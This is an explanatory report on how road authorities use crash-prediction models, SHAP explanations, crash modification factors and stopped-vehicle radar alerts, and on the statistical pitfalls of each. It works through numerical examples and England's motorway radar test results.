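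The empirical Bayes correction is still useful despite these results. Eight years of records average out much of the random variation that the correction removes, but an authority with only three years of records has more left to remove. Engineers also need an expected number of crashes to judge a treatment afterwards, which a sorted list doesn't provide. Patel's measure gives higher scores for finding where crashes happen, so it favors busy roads, as a raw count does.

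Machine learning did better in other comparisons. *Enhancing Crash Frequency Modeling Based on Augmented Multi-Type Data* reports that XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, predicted crash counts better than a traditional model designed for data with many zeros. Zhang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (*Learning Multimodal Embeddings for Traffic Accident Prediction and Causal Estimation*, 2025) used nine million crash records from six US states and tested their models on later years. Adding satellite images to a graph neural network improved its accuracy by 3.7 percent on average. Their main comparison includes ten other models but not a simple ranking by past crashes, so it doesn't contradict Patel's finding.

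Patel also found that the networks could be unstable. Training the same model three times with identical settings gave scores of 75.5, 83.2 and 84.5 percent on one test. Before buying such a model, an authority can ask for results from several training runs. If a site moves far up or down the list between runs, its rank isn't reliable.

### Ranks that look exact

A list numbered from 1 to 500 implies more precision than the data can support. The junction from the earlier example has 8 recorded crashes and an estimate of 5. A second junction, identical in the data except that it has 6 recorded crashes, has an estimate of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, so it ranks lower. But under the model's assumptions, the 95 percent interval for the true average runs from 2.4 to 8.5 for the first junction and from 1.7 to 7.2 for the second, and there is about a 31 percent chance that the ranking has them in the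 wrong order.

Uncertainty in the ranking matters most at the budget cutoff. If an authority can treat 20 junctions, the twentieth and twenty-first may be practically tied, and it would be reasonable to choose between them on cost or ease of construction. An engineer whose software shows no uncertainty intervals can drop one year of data and rank the sites again, and any sites that easily change places were close in the original ranking.

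A better list would show how uncertain each ranking is. *A New Spatial Count Data Model with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2020) calculates each road segment's probability of being among the worst 5 percent in the network. The results differed markedly from the observed crash counts. An ordinary list might place a segment with a 90 percent probability next to one with a 40 percent probability, but an engineer would probably want more evidence before spending money on the second.

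### High accuracy on rare crashes

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of models that predict how severe a crash will be. Suppose 10 of 1,000 crashes are fatal. A model that labels all 1,000 as non-fatal is 99 percent accurate but finds none of the fatal crashes. A second model labels 50 crashes as fatal, including 8 of the 10 that are. Its 42 false alarms and 2 missed fatal crashes lower its accuracy to 95.6 percent, but it is far more useful.

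The same problem affects models that predict where and when crashes occur. In Patel's London data, 99.97 percent of the daily crash counts for individual segments were zero, so a model that never predicted a crash would almost always be right. Accuracy close to the share of the most common outcome is a warning sign, and the engineer should ask for the sensitivity and precision on severe crashes alone. For the second model, these are 80 percent and 16 percent.

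Anyone using crash predictions to rank sites should also ask who rated the severity of the crashes. *Road Crash Analysis and Modeling* (2025), a systematic review, cites a comparison of police and medical assessments in which the police overestimated injury severity in 45 to 90 percent of cases. A model trained on police ratings learns to predict those ratings, and testing it against the same ratings will not reveal where they are wrong.

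### Crashes missing from the records

A road with few recorded crashes may be safe, or people may not be reporting the crashes that happen there. According to *Road Crash Analysis and Modeling*, official reports particularly under-represent motorcyclists, cyclists and young people. Suppose one junction has 10 injury crashes, mostly between cars, and police record 8. Another has 15, mostly involving cyclists, and police record 6. A ranking based on police records would place the second junction below the first, even though it has more injury crashes.

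Neither the empirical Bayes correction nor a test on later years would fix under-reporting in police records. The correction combines a prediction fitted to those records with a count taken from them, and the later records have the same gap. A model can therefore pass every test against these records and still direct money away from the people whose injuries go unrecorded. The International Transport Forum notes that under-reporting is greatest in lower-income regions, which often need safety work most.

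Ambulance or hospital data can reveal gaps in police crash records, for example by showing many injured cyclists on streets where police recorded almost none. Sweden combines police and hospital reports in a national system for this reason. Data from connected cars help less because, as the National Academies note, they come disproportionately from newer vehicles and don't cover pedestrians and cyclists.

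Police may also record a crash in the wrong place. The same review cites a study that found inaccurate locations in about a third of crash reports. These errors can make one junction look safe and its neighbour look dangerous. An analyst who sees dozens of crashes at exactly the same coordinates, or a very high count beside an unexpected zero, should check the original reports.

### Another city, another kind of road

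A model may also perform worse outside the places where it was trained. *Ozone* (2026) describes a research platform whose crash-risk model was trained on data from two cities and tested on a third. The model's area under the curve, roughly the chance that it scores a randomly chosen risky case above a randomly chosen safe one, fell from 0.86 within a city to 0.79 in a new one. The paper describes this as retaining 92 percent of the performance, but guessing would score 0.5, so the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

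Some studies don't test whether their predictions transfer to a new region. *Bayesian Selection of Edge Spectral Modes for Crash Counts* (2026), which models Barcelona and Bogotá, hides the crash count for one road segment at a time and predicts it with the counts for all the others available. This validation shows how well the model fills a gap in a known network, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't test transfer.

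The same design choice can have opposite effects in two parts of the same city. Patel examined 11 design choices that had seemed to matter in one London borough, but further testing did not confirm that seven of them did. One method of rescaling the input data raised accuracy by 5.8 points in that borough and lowered it by 39.7 points in a second.

How well a model ranks sites also depends on the type of road. In Delaware, Zhang and colleagues' best model had an area under the curve of 96.4 percent overall, but 91.8 percent on residential streets, 80.0 percent on motorways and 78.7 percent on trunk roads. The overall score is higher than the score for any of the eight road types reported separately. That can happen because the overall score also measures how well the model tells a motorway from a quiet street, which an engineer can do without software. The model was weakest on fast roads,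 and motorways and trunk roads had the most crashes per segment. A highway agency that runs only trunk roads should judge the model by its trunk-road score of 78.7 percent.

One quick check is to compare the total number of predicted crashes with the number recorded. If a model predicts 300 crashes a year on a network where police record 180, some part of the model doesn't fit that network. Local adjustment, which rescales or refits the model to local crash records, can correct the total, but rescaling alone doesn't change the ranking of the sites.

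### Near misses are not crashes

Because crashes are rare, some authorities count near misses. Software tracks vehicles and people in video and flags conflicts, which would probably have ended in a crash if nobody had braked or swerved. The International Transport Forum says authorities can use such measures to estimate the effect of a treatment within weeks, whereas estimates from serious and fatal crashes take at least three to five years of data.

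Ranking sites by conflicts works only if more conflicts mean more crashes. That may not be true where drivers see each other well enough to brake in time, or at a hidden junction, where there are few near misses because drivers about to collide don't react. Conflicts also differ in severity. A crowded car park may have many at walking speed, while a rural crossroads has only a few at 60 mph. The International Transport Forum warns that misusing these measures could lead to fewer crashes but more deaths and serious injuries. Some developers now account for speed, collision angle and how vulnerable the road users are.

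The conversion from conflicts to crashes depends heavily on the method. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) estimated yearly crashes at five intersections from conflicts in a computer simulation and compared them with real crash counts. The predictions fell within the 95 percent confidence interval at all five intersections when a machine-learning model simulated the drivers, but at none when the simulation used the Wiedemann model, a long-established set of rules for how drivers follow each other. With data pooled across intersections, the machine-learning predictions fell within the interval at three of the five and the Wiedemann predictions again at none.

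Five intersections is a very small sample, and the test is lenient when crashes are rare. If an intersection had two crashes in a year, any prediction from about 0.2 to 7.2 would count as a success. Counting conflicts from video avoids having to simulate drivers, but an engineer still needs evidence that the conflicts correspond to crashes at similar sites. If a video report gives only a number of conflicts, or converts them into crashes without checking against crash records, she should use it to decide where to look more closely.

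### Road features read from images

Many road networks lack a complete record of their signs, barriers and lights, so authorities have started using image recognition to build one. The results can be used in a crash prediction model or a safety rating. For example, the International Road Assessment Programme, a charity, gives roads one to five stars based on their features, not their crash history.

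The National Academies describe software that finds streetlights in roadside images. In a test on 70 miles of Oregon highway, its precision was at least 98 percent and its sensitivity at least 90 percent. It could therefore have missed up to one streetlight in ten, and each missed light makes the road look darker than it is. Oregon had used lighting as a risk factor in an earlier safety assessment, so a missed light could make a road rank as more dangerous in a similar assessment.

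These errors tended to occur in particular settings. The software confused steel bridges with the sky, probably because few of the worldwide images it was trained on showed such bridges. It could miss lights when the survey vehicle drove near the median, and it couldn't tell whether a light on the left served the vehicle's own side of the road. An engineer may therefore find several errors together on one bridge or interchange, even when the overall accuracy is high. A feature that disappears from the data at the start of a bridge and returns at the end is worth checking against the images.

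She should also check when the images were taken. Some images in the Oregon test came from 2019 and others from 2023, and the landscape and message boards had changed in between. The test area was rural and suburban, and an Oregon safety engineer pointed out that urban backgrounds are usually more complicated.

### What a site visit can correct

On a site visit, an engineer can compare the data with the road. She can see that a junction recorded as unlit has lights, that the speed limit in the database is wrong, or that a crash plotted on the main road must have happened on the service road beside it. She may also find that somebody has already done safety work there. The International Transport Forum notes that high-risk locations often get such work soon after a problem shows up in the data, and that keeping an accurate log of it is particularly difficult. Local residents may tell her about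 unreported collisions.

When she finds an error like this, she should correct the data and run the ranking again. Moving the one site by hand leaves the same mistake at any other sites it affects. If image recognition missed the lights on one steel bridge, it probably missed them on others.

A site visit can't confirm the predicted number of crashes or show whether a high crash count was due to chance, because the road looks the same either way.

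A site visit can also make a wrong ranking seem right. An inspector who knows that a junction is near the top of the list will look for defects, and most junctions have some. Faded markings there are weak evidence for the ranking unless she knows how many lower-ranked junctions have them too. An authority can include some lower-ranked junctions in the inspection round without telling the inspector which ones they are. The experts at the International Transport Forum's roundtable agreed that road safety specialists should check the results of such models, but the roundtable's report doesn't estimate how many errors these checks would catch.

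Inspections also usually cover only the top of the list, so they miss dangerous sites that the model ranked low. The International Transport Forum gives the example of a road that the model rates as perfectly safe even though several fatal crashes happened at one place on it within three years. The crashes may have been bad luck, or the data may lack whatever makes the place dangerous. An engineer can find such places by making a second list of the sites where the observed crash count most exceeds the prediction, and inspecting some of them.

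## Choosing a safety treatment from a model's explanation

Once a site is on the list, the engineer has to decide what to change there. Many crash models now come with an explanation that shows how much each input, such as traffic, lighting or the speed limit, raised or lowered the prediction. These numbers describe how the model arrives at its prediction. Changing the road can have the opposite effect from the one they imply, so the input with the biggest number is not necessarily the one to fix.

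### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a popular method for explaining a model's predictions. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the gap between the prediction for one site and the average prediction.

Take 200 junctions with these average crash counts over five years:

| | Lit | Unlit |
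|---|---|---|
| Busy junctions | 80 sites, 8 crashes each | 20 sites, 10 crashes each |
| Quiet junctions | 20 sites, 1.6 crashes each | 80 sites, 2 crashes each |

A model that has learned these four averages exactly predicts 8 crashes for a busy, lit junction. The average over all 200 junctions is 5.16, so SHAP divides the difference of 2.84 crashes between traffic and lighting. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in each possible order, and averages the changes in the prediction. If lighting comes first, the prediction rises from 5.16 to 6.72, the average for all lit junctions, and traffic then raises it to 8. If traffic comes first, the prediction rises to 8.4, the average for all busy junctions, and lighting then lowers it to 8. Lighting contributes +1.56 in the first order and −0.40 in the second, an average of +0.58. Traffic gets the remaining +2.26.

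With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

Here φⱼ is the SHAP value of input j, p is the number of inputs, S is any set of the other inputs, and f(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

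In the example, SHAP shows lighting adding 0.58 crashes, although the same model predicts 10 crashes for a busy junction without lights and 8 for one with them. Lit junctions are more likely to be busy, so SHAP attributes some of the effect of traffic to lighting. Another common version of SHAP ignores the link between the two inputs and fills in the missing one from all 200 junctions, which gives lighting −0.68 at the same junction. Both calculations are correct, so an engineer needs to know which version her software uses before she interprets the plus or minus sign.

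To rank inputs across a whole dataset, analysts usually average the size of the SHAP values and ignore their direction. The resulting bar chart can put lighting near the top without showing whether it is associated with more crashes or fewer.

### When lights seem to cause crashes

In the table, lit junctions have 20 percent fewer crashes than unlit ones in both traffic groups. But most lit junctions are busy. The 100 lit junctions average (80 × 8 + 20 × 1.6)/100 = 6.72 crashes, and the 100 unlit ones average (20 × 10 + 80 × 2)/100 = 3.6. Without traffic counts, the model can only learn these two averages, and the SHAP value for lighting is +1.56 at every lit junction.

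An engineer who reads that as a cause would remove the lights, expecting the 672 crashes at lit junctions to fall to 360. But if lighting accounts for the 20 percent difference within each group, crashes there would rise to 840.

Lit junctions do have more crashes, so the model has not made a mistake, and it may rank sites quite well by using lighting as a sign of heavy traffic. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, shows the same thing with simulated customers of a software company. Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew their subscriptions, because the people who relied on the product most did both. The finance department can use bug reports to forecast revenue, but adding bugs would not make customers more likely to renew.

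Such patterns are common in road data because authorities put treatments where the crashes are. *Recommended Protocols for Developing Crash Modification Factors* (Carter, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of left-turn lanes, which engineers tend to build at junctions with many left-turn crashes. A model can then associate the lanes with more crashes even if they prevent some. Chevron signs can look harmful if they stand on the curves with the worst roadside hazards and the data omit those hazards. *Road Crash Analysis and Modeling* describes the same problem with speed enforcement.

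The engineer could have caught the lighting error by comparing lit and unlit junctions with similar traffic. This check works only for factors that somebody recorded. Claims Journal's *Researchers Identify Links Between Visibility and Safety From Roadway Lighting* (2013) notes that authorities tend to install lighting with other improvements, such as traffic signals, so even the 20 percent might be partly due to the signals.

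### Inputs that stand in for each other

Suppose an authority always installs lights and signals together. One model subtracts two crashes for lights, a second subtracts two for signals, and a third subtracts one for each. All three make identical predictions at every junction, so no accuracy test on these data can distinguish them. The version of SHAP that ignores links between inputs credits the lights in the first model, the signals in the second and both equally in the third. The version that gave +0.58 in the lighting example splits the credit equally in all three, because knowing that a junction has one treatment reveals that it has the other. Neither result shows which treatment prevents crashes.

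Real inputs rarely overlap this completely, but importance can still move from one to another when an analyst retrains the model. In the simulation by Dillon and colleagues, advertising spending was among the three most important inputs although it had no effect on renewals. It was closely related to two inputs that did affect renewals, and the algorithm favoured simple models, so the algorithm used advertising spending as a summary of both.

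An engineer can ask the analyst to retrain the model several times and compare the top inputs. She can also ask which inputs are strongly correlated and treat each correlated group as one item. If "lighting" and "signals" swap ranks between runs, the explanation gives her no reason to prefer one treatment to the other. A stable ranking is better, but it can still be wrong, and the ranking in the lighting example would be wrong however many times the analyst retrained the model.

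Some software also lets the user change an input and see a new prediction. An engineer might change the speed limit on a wide arterial from 50 to 30. If nearly all the roads with a limit of 30 in the data are narrow residential streets, the model has no evidence about wide arterials with that limit, but the software will still show a prediction. Causal studies must meet a condition called overlap, which *An Integrated Causal Inference Framework for Traffic Safety Modeling* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains as having a meaningful range of the treatment among places that are otherwise alike. In that study's data from the Miami area, greenery filled between 1 and 25 percent of the street images in each part of the city, so a prediction for a street with 40 percent would be guesswork. Before using a "what if" result, an engineer should check how many real sites resemble the imagined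 one.

### How before-and-after studies measure a treatment

Engineers measure a treatment's effect on crashes with a crash modification factor (CMF), where 0.8 means a 20 percent reduction. To calculate a CMF, researchers have to estimate how many crashes a treated site would have had without the treatment, and the result depends on the method they use.

Suppose an authority treats 20 junctions that had 100 crashes in the years before, and they have 60 in an equally long period afterwards. A naive study divides 60 by 100 and gets a CMF of 0.60. A study with a comparison group also counts crashes at similar untreated junctions nearby. If those fell from 200 to 180 over the same years, the treated junctions would probably have dropped to 90 without treatment, so the CMF is 60/90, or 0.67.

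An empirical Bayes study also corrects for regression to the mean, using a crash prediction model based on similar untreated sites. Suppose this lowers the expected crashes in the earlier period from 100 to 80. Adjusting for changes in traffic and general trends again takes off a tenth, leaving 72. The CMF is then about 60/72, or 0.83, so a treatment that seemed to remove 40 percent of crashes has removed about 17 percent. Carter and colleagues illustrate the bias with an error of similar size, a CMF of 0.55 where the true value is 0.80.

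Even an empirical Bayes study can misjudge a treatment's effect if the authority resurfaced the road in the same year or the police changed how they report crashes. Choosing the treated sites at random would be more rigorous, but road authorities seldom do it, partly because they worry about liability. Some treatments also rarely allow a before-and-after comparison. Authorities rarely rebuild a road just to widen its median, so researchers compare roads that already have wide and narrow medians, which has the same problem as the comparison of lit junctions. Carter and colleagues cite earlier research which found that regression models predict total crashes well but do not satisfactorily isolate the effect of a single road feature. A model can therefore be good enough for the empirical Bayes calculation but a poor source of CMFs.

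Published estimates show a much smaller effect from lighting than either number in the example. CMF Clearinghouse's *Install intersection lighting*, an entry in a US government database of CMFs, gives 0.881 for night-time crashes, with a standard error of 0.054 and a 95 percent interval from about 0.78 to 0.99. At a junction with ten crashes a year, three of them at night, lighting would prevent about 0.36 crashes a year, less than 4 percent of the total. The estimate comes from a 2010 study by Donnell, Porter and Shankar. The CMF Clearinghouse notes that the study found a much lower benefit at Minnesota intersections than earlier publications had.

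Daytime crashes are a useful check because the lights are off. Another entry in the CMF Clearinghouse gives intersection lighting a CMF of 0.92 at night and 1.05 by day. The apparent daytime increase may be chance, or lit intersections may differ from unlit ones in some other way. The ratio of night to day crashes was about 12 percent lower with lighting (0.92/1.05 = 0.88). A project for the Virginia Department of Transportation also found that this ratio fell by 2.9 percent for each additional lux of minimum light at an intersection. A causal effect is more plausible when more light goes with a bigger reduction.

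The type of road matters too. Researchers for Washington State's transportation department, WSDOT, concluded that continuous lighting along a road contributed negligibly to reducing night-time crashes. An importance score for "lighting" would not distinguish continuous lighting from other uses of lighting.

### Crash studies that turn importance into advice

Some recent studies recommend treatments directly from importance scores. Chakraborty and Das (2025), in *A Dimensionality-Reduced XAI Framework for Roundabout Crash Severity Insights*, sorted 6,448 roundabout crashes in Ohio into four groups and used SHAP to find which factors were associated with severe injuries in each. They recommend better lighting, improved signs and layout at entries, and road surfaces with more grip. They acknowledge that SHAP reflects associations in the model and may not capture causes.

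The study is weak evidence for those recommendations, though they may well be sensible. Its data contain only crashes, so it can show which crashes were worse but not whether a treatment would have prevented any. In the group where cars hit fixed objects, the typical conditions included dark roads both with and without lighting. Darkness can be important in such a model for reasons other than a lack of street lights.

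*RaX-Crash* (2025) ranks a model's inputs by SHAP "for policy interpretation". The model predicted injury severity with 78 percent accuracy but identified only 7.7 percent of the fatal cases. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how the model distinguishes less serious outcomes, and a city trying to reduce deaths would learn little from it.

Other inputs matter to the prediction, but a road engineer cannot change them. In *Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection* (2025), the age of the youngest occupant had the widest range of SHAP values. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), which studies crashes of automated vehicles, found that the movement of the other party was the strongest input for crashes with no injury or a minor one, but the ranking differed for the most severe crashes. The paper uses these rankings to suggest which situations safety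 tests should emphasise, which is a more modest use because a test can at least show whether the suggestion was right.

Sun and colleagues tried to estimate causes directly. They divided the Miami area into 1,042 squares, measured what was visible in about 228,000 street images, and used a method called double machine learning. The lighting example can illustrate its three steps. The first model predicts from traffic alone whether a junction has lights, giving 80 percent for busy junctions and 20 percent for quiet ones. The second predicts crashes from traffic alone, giving 8.4 and 1.92. The last step uses the two models' prediction errors to check whether junctions with more lighting than predicted had fewer crashes than predicted. In this example, lighting prevents 1.2 crashes per junction, the average of 2 at a busy junction and 0.4 at a quiet one. The raw comparison had shown 3.12 more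 crashes at lit junctions.

Of the five visual features that Sun and colleagues tested, only greenery had a consistent effect across four algorithms. They estimated 6.38 fewer crashes per square for each standard deviation of extra greenery, with a 95 percent interval from 2.08 to 10.69. An ordinary regression gave 13.52, so a planner who used it to set a planting budget would have expected more than twice the estimated reduction in crashes.

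Even 6.38 may be too high. The method adjusts only for what the researchers measured, and the 17 candidate variables they list include no traffic counts or speeds. The share of each image that cars take up is a rough substitute. If busy, fast roads have less greenery, the estimate could still attribute some of their extra crashes to the lack of greenery. Their table also describes the measure as "terrain (grass/greenery)", so it isn't clear that the result applies to street trees. Zhang and colleagues use a related method that matches treated places with untreated ones that were about equally likely to get the treatment, but it also adjusts only for measured variables.

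### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explanations are still useful for finding out what a model has learned. If a crash model depends heavily on the speed limit, an engineer might check the data and find that someone filled in most of the limits by road class, as in the Bogotá model. The speed limit would then be a proxy for road class. Dillon and colleagues list diagnosing problems among the good uses of SHAP. In their example, the odd result about bug reports led the analysts to recheck their data and then ask colleagues who knew the customers, and those colleagues supplied the real reason.

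An explanation can also suggest where to look. If darkness and cars leaving the road stand out in the SHAP chart for one roundabout, an engineer could visit at night and may find that drivers can't see the central island. The visit and the crash reports then provide evidence that the chart did not.

It is much less certain whether explanations make people better at rejecting wrong outputs. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct. That reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. The experiments summarised in *Trusting the Tool* had more favourable results when the explanation made an answer easy to check.

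A SHAP chart for a crash model can't be checked so easily, and it also creates a risk that these experiments don't measure. Even if the prediction is right and the chart describes the model accurately, an engineer can choose a harmful treatment because she took the chart as an answer to a different question. Chakraborty and Das suggest showing the number of cases and the uncertainty beside each importance rank. This would help with inputs based on only a few crashes, but it wouldn't prevent the lighting error, since more data would only make the misleading difference look more certain.

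### Evidence to require before choosing a treatment

The engineer should first be able to say which crashes the treatment is meant to prevent and how, not just that "lighting ranks second." For example, "Five drivers left the road at this unlit bend at night" meets this standard, and someone can check it against the crash reports and on site.

She then needs a CMF for that kind of crash on that kind of road. CMF Clearinghouse's *Better CMFs, safer roadways* recommends looking for a rigorous design with a reference group or random assignment, a large and varied set of sites over several years, and a small standard error. The Clearinghouse also rates its CMFs from one to five stars. The original study is also worth checking. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Crash Modification Factors (CMFs)*, a briefing sheet for local and rural road owners, lists a CMF of 0.98 for widening shoulders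 among treatments for cars running off the road, but the study it cites covers urban freeway interchanges.

FHWA gives the example of a rural road that averages ten crashes a year on its curves, where advance warning signs with a crash modification factor (CMF) of 0.70 would leave seven. The ten has to be a long-run average. If it is last year's count and the empirical Bayes estimate is seven, the signs would prevent about two crashes a year, not three. FHWA also warns against multiplying the CMFs of treatments that target the same crashes. Multiplying 0.70 for warning signs by 0.65 for roadside delineators would seem to cut crashes on curves by more than half, but a driver who has already slowed for the sign has less need of the delineator.

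The engineer should also check the effect on other types of crashes. Carter and colleagues note that a new traffic signal generally reduces right-angle crashes and increases rear-end ones, so a model of right-angle crashes alone would make signals look better than they are.

Many newer treatments have no good CMF. An authority that still wants to act on a model's suggestion can run a trial, installing the treatment at a randomly chosen half of the eligible sites and comparing them with the rest. Because crashes are rare, the trial may need dozens of sites and several years. Until the results are in, the case for the treatment rests on the engineer's judgement, and the project file should record this.

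## Acting on alerts and recommendations in a traffic control room

Control-room operators have less time to check AI outputs than engineers, who can read the crash reports when they doubt a recommended treatment. An operator may have a minute to judge an alert about a car stopped in a live lane, while traffic keeps approaching the car. Other outputs change too quickly to check one at a time, or describe risks that no camera can show.

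### From an alert to a closed lane

Much of the best public evidence comes from England's "all lane running" motorways, where the hard shoulder is now a traffic lane and a driver who breaks down may have to stop in fast traffic. Roadside radar tracks vehicles and raises an alert when one stops. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, describes the response in its *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (December 2022). Software shows the alert to an operator and immediately sets "Report of obstruction" on the message signs upstream. The operator turns a camera to the spot and classifies the alert as a vehicle in a live lane, in an emergency area or outside the traffic lanes. She closes any blocked lane with a red X and can send a traffic officer. Her log of what she found later serves as the main record of how good the alerts were.

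The warning sign therefore comes on before anyone has looked at the road. This division of work is sensible because an unnecessary warning does little harm and is easy to remove, while closing the wrong lane pushes traffic into the others. But drivers also see the false alarms, which the regulator warned could reduce their confidence in the system.

A second system, MIDAS, measures speed and flow with detectors in or beside the road. When it detects a queue, it automatically lowers the speed limits, which is also a sign to the operator that something may have happened. MIDAS works best in heavy traffic. The radar matters most at night, when a single stopped car may not cause a queue. In slow traffic, the radar would raise an alert for every car that paused, so the software suppresses radar alerts when traffic is moving at 40 mph or less. In a traffic jam, a vehicle may therefore have broken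 down even if the operator sees no radar alert.

The outputs in a control room leave very different amounts of time for a check. The times below are rough:

| Output | Time before acting | What a check can show |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped-vehicle alert | A minute or two | Whether a vehicle is there now |
| Queue alert | A minute or two, with lower limits often already showing | Where the queue starts and why |
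| Crash-risk warning | Several minutes | Whether the data are current, but not whether the risk is real |
| Ramp-metering rate | About a minute until the next update | Whether the rate fits the traffic at that ramp |
| Adaptive signal timing | None for each change | Whether queues and waits look reasonable over an hour |

### How rare events produce false alerts

Suppose 20 vehicles stop on a road in one day. A system detects 18 of them and also raises 200 false alerts. Its sensitivity is 90 percent, but its precision is only 8 percent (18 of 218 alerts). The operator gets an alert every 6.6 minutes on average.

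The system may still be very accurate at each check. If it examines every 100-metre section of a 100-kilometre road once a minute, it makes 1.44 million checks a day, so 200 false alerts amount to about one in every 7,200 checks. Nearly all of those checks are of sections with no stopped vehicle, so even this low error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. On a quieter day with 10 stopped vehicles, the same system would detect 9 and still raise 200 false alerts, so its precision would fall to about 4 percent.

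The authority could set a stricter threshold. If the system then detects 14 vehicles and raises 40 false alerts a day, precision rises to 14/54, or 26 percent, and alerts come about every 27 minutes. At 30 seconds per camera check, the operator spends 27 minutes a day checking alerts instead of 109. But the system misses 6 vehicles instead of 2.

The looser threshold is safer only if the operator keeps checking alerts. If she skips alerts at random, she has to check at least 14 out of every 18, or 78 percent, to find as many stopped vehicles as she would by checking every alert from the stricter system. After a week in which 92 percent of alerts were false, she may well be checking fewer than that. To choose a threshold, an authority therefore needs to know what its operators do with the alerts as well as how the detector performed in tests.

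### What the tests of England's radar found

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways, tests the radar by comparing 24 hours of alerts with recorded camera footage. It requires the radar to detect at least 80 percent of stopped vehicles, raise alerts within 20 seconds, and keep false alerts below 15 percent of the total. The company told the regulator that these levels partly reflected what the technology could do at the time, and that detecting more vehicles would have meant slower alerts.

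The later figures come from the regulator's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023) and *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026):

| | Required | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles detected | At least 80% | 67.5% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| False alerts | Below 15% | 74.8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
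| Average time to alert | 20 seconds | 47.6 s | 12.2 s | 12.9 s | 16.2 s |
| Motorway schemes tested | | 17 | 21 | 12 | 25 |

The 2022 system failed all three requirements. In the Midlands, the worst region, it detected 59.6 percent of stopped vehicles, and 83.5 percent of its alerts were false. Earlier that year, National Highways had assumed that the radar met its requirements when it estimated that the radar would cut the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8 percent. The estimate therefore didn't describe the system that operators were using.

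Some of the improvement in 2023 was real. National Highways had changed the software, partly to filter out repeated alerts from cars in queues. But it had also changed the test, so the 2022 and 2023 figures aren't comparable. The company applied both tests to data from three pilot sites, collected before and after the software change, and performance improved under both. The regulator's staff also saw far fewer false alerts when they visited a control room.

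The new test leaves out every alert that footage can't confirm or rule out. In 2023 it left out 3,286 of 3,850 alerts, or 85 percent. Usually the camera had been pointing elsewhere at the time of the reported stop. If it then turned and showed an empty road, the alert might have been false, or the driver might have moved off. Short stops are common, and on the M20 more than half of verified stops lasted less than 135 seconds.

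This makes the 5 percent false-alert rate for 2025 much less certain than it looks. At 19 of the schemes tested, the radar raised 3,129 alerts, of which 2,092 could not be verified. About 60 of the other 1,037, or 6 percent, were false. If every unverified alert was real, the false-alert rate at these schemes was 2 percent, and if every one was false, it was 69 percent. The true rate is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the test can't show what it is. In the regulator's table, the column for alerts that did match a stopped vehicle is wrongly headed "not related to an event".

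Operators face the same ambiguity during a shift. An operator who turns the camera and finds nothing should log the alert as "not confirmed" rather than "false". Otherwise the log will overstate the radar's false alarms, and operators who read it may trust the radar less than they should.

Missed vehicles also deserve more attention than the national average suggests. In 2025, the radar detected 786 of the 926 stops that testers saw and missed the other 140. It detected 88 percent of the 786 within 20 seconds, so it gave a prompt alert for about three in four stopped vehicles. National Highways' *BBC Panorama on smart motorway technology* reports that the radar detects over 2,000 stopped vehicles a month in live lanes. If it detects 85 to 89 percent of such stops, it misses roughly another 250 to 350 a month, although a phone call or a queue may reveal some of them.

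Results for individual roads vary more. The trade magazine Highways reported that one scheme detected only 66 percent of stopped vehicles in the 2023 tests. When only detections within 20 seconds were counted, fewer than half of the schemes reached the required rate, and the lowest rate was 47 percent. In 2025, six of the 25 schemes missed the detection target. One of them, on the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, had missed it three years in a row. It detected 22 of 29 stopped vehicles in 2025, or 76 percent, but with so few vehicles the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 88 percent. A manager can't tell from a single day's test whether such a road meets the target, but three failures in a row are a reason to investigate.

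A few alerts can take much longer than the average delay. On the M1 between junctions 32 and 35a, the radar's 13 detections took 47.5 seconds on average. Ten came within 20 seconds, so the other three must have averaged at least 139 seconds.

When the radar misses a vehicle, the operator gets no alert to accept or reject. *Highways* reported on a fatal M4 crash in which the system gave no alert about a stopped vehicle. National Highways said the scheme was still going through operational acceptance at the time. This was an omission error, but it counts as over-reliance only if the operator had another way to find the vehicle, such as a camera patrol she had stopped doing because of the radar.

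Other countries use image recognition to find incidents in camera footage. India is planning a monitoring network on almost 50,000 km of highway by 2029, according to Mint's *Government plans ₹6,000 crore highway surveillance network by 2029*. Business Today's *Dwarka Expressway to Bengaluru–Mysuru* describes systems already in use, but relies largely on a supplier's account and gives no detection or false-alert rates. National Highways has tried similar software to review its test footage. The software could extend the tests well beyond 24 hours, but the company would still need people to check a sample, since the software may misjudge dark or distant vehicles that are hard to see on camera.

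### What operators do with the alerts

National Highways wanted operators to classify 95 percent of alerts within 90 seconds, but between April and August 2022 they did so for fewer than 70 percent. The regulator considered this less important than the radar's failures because it doesn't directly affect the system's safety benefit. That seems a little generous, since the lane stays open until an operator closes it. Some incidents set off hundreds of alerts in a short time, and staff in the West Midlands told the regulator that cameras on the new system were slow to turn and zoom, so the delays weren't necessarily due to carelessness.

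James, Sharpe and Cornwell (2021), in *Response Current Practices*, drew on interviews at road authorities to study control rooms in England, Scotland, Austria and the Netherlands. The interviews suggest that, over time, too many false alarms make operators distrust the technology and disengage from it. They also concluded that detection gives operators a better picture of the road, and that firm procedures limit how much individual attitudes affect the response. They recommend testing a system with operators before introducing it. The study doesn't measure how often operators ignored real alerts.

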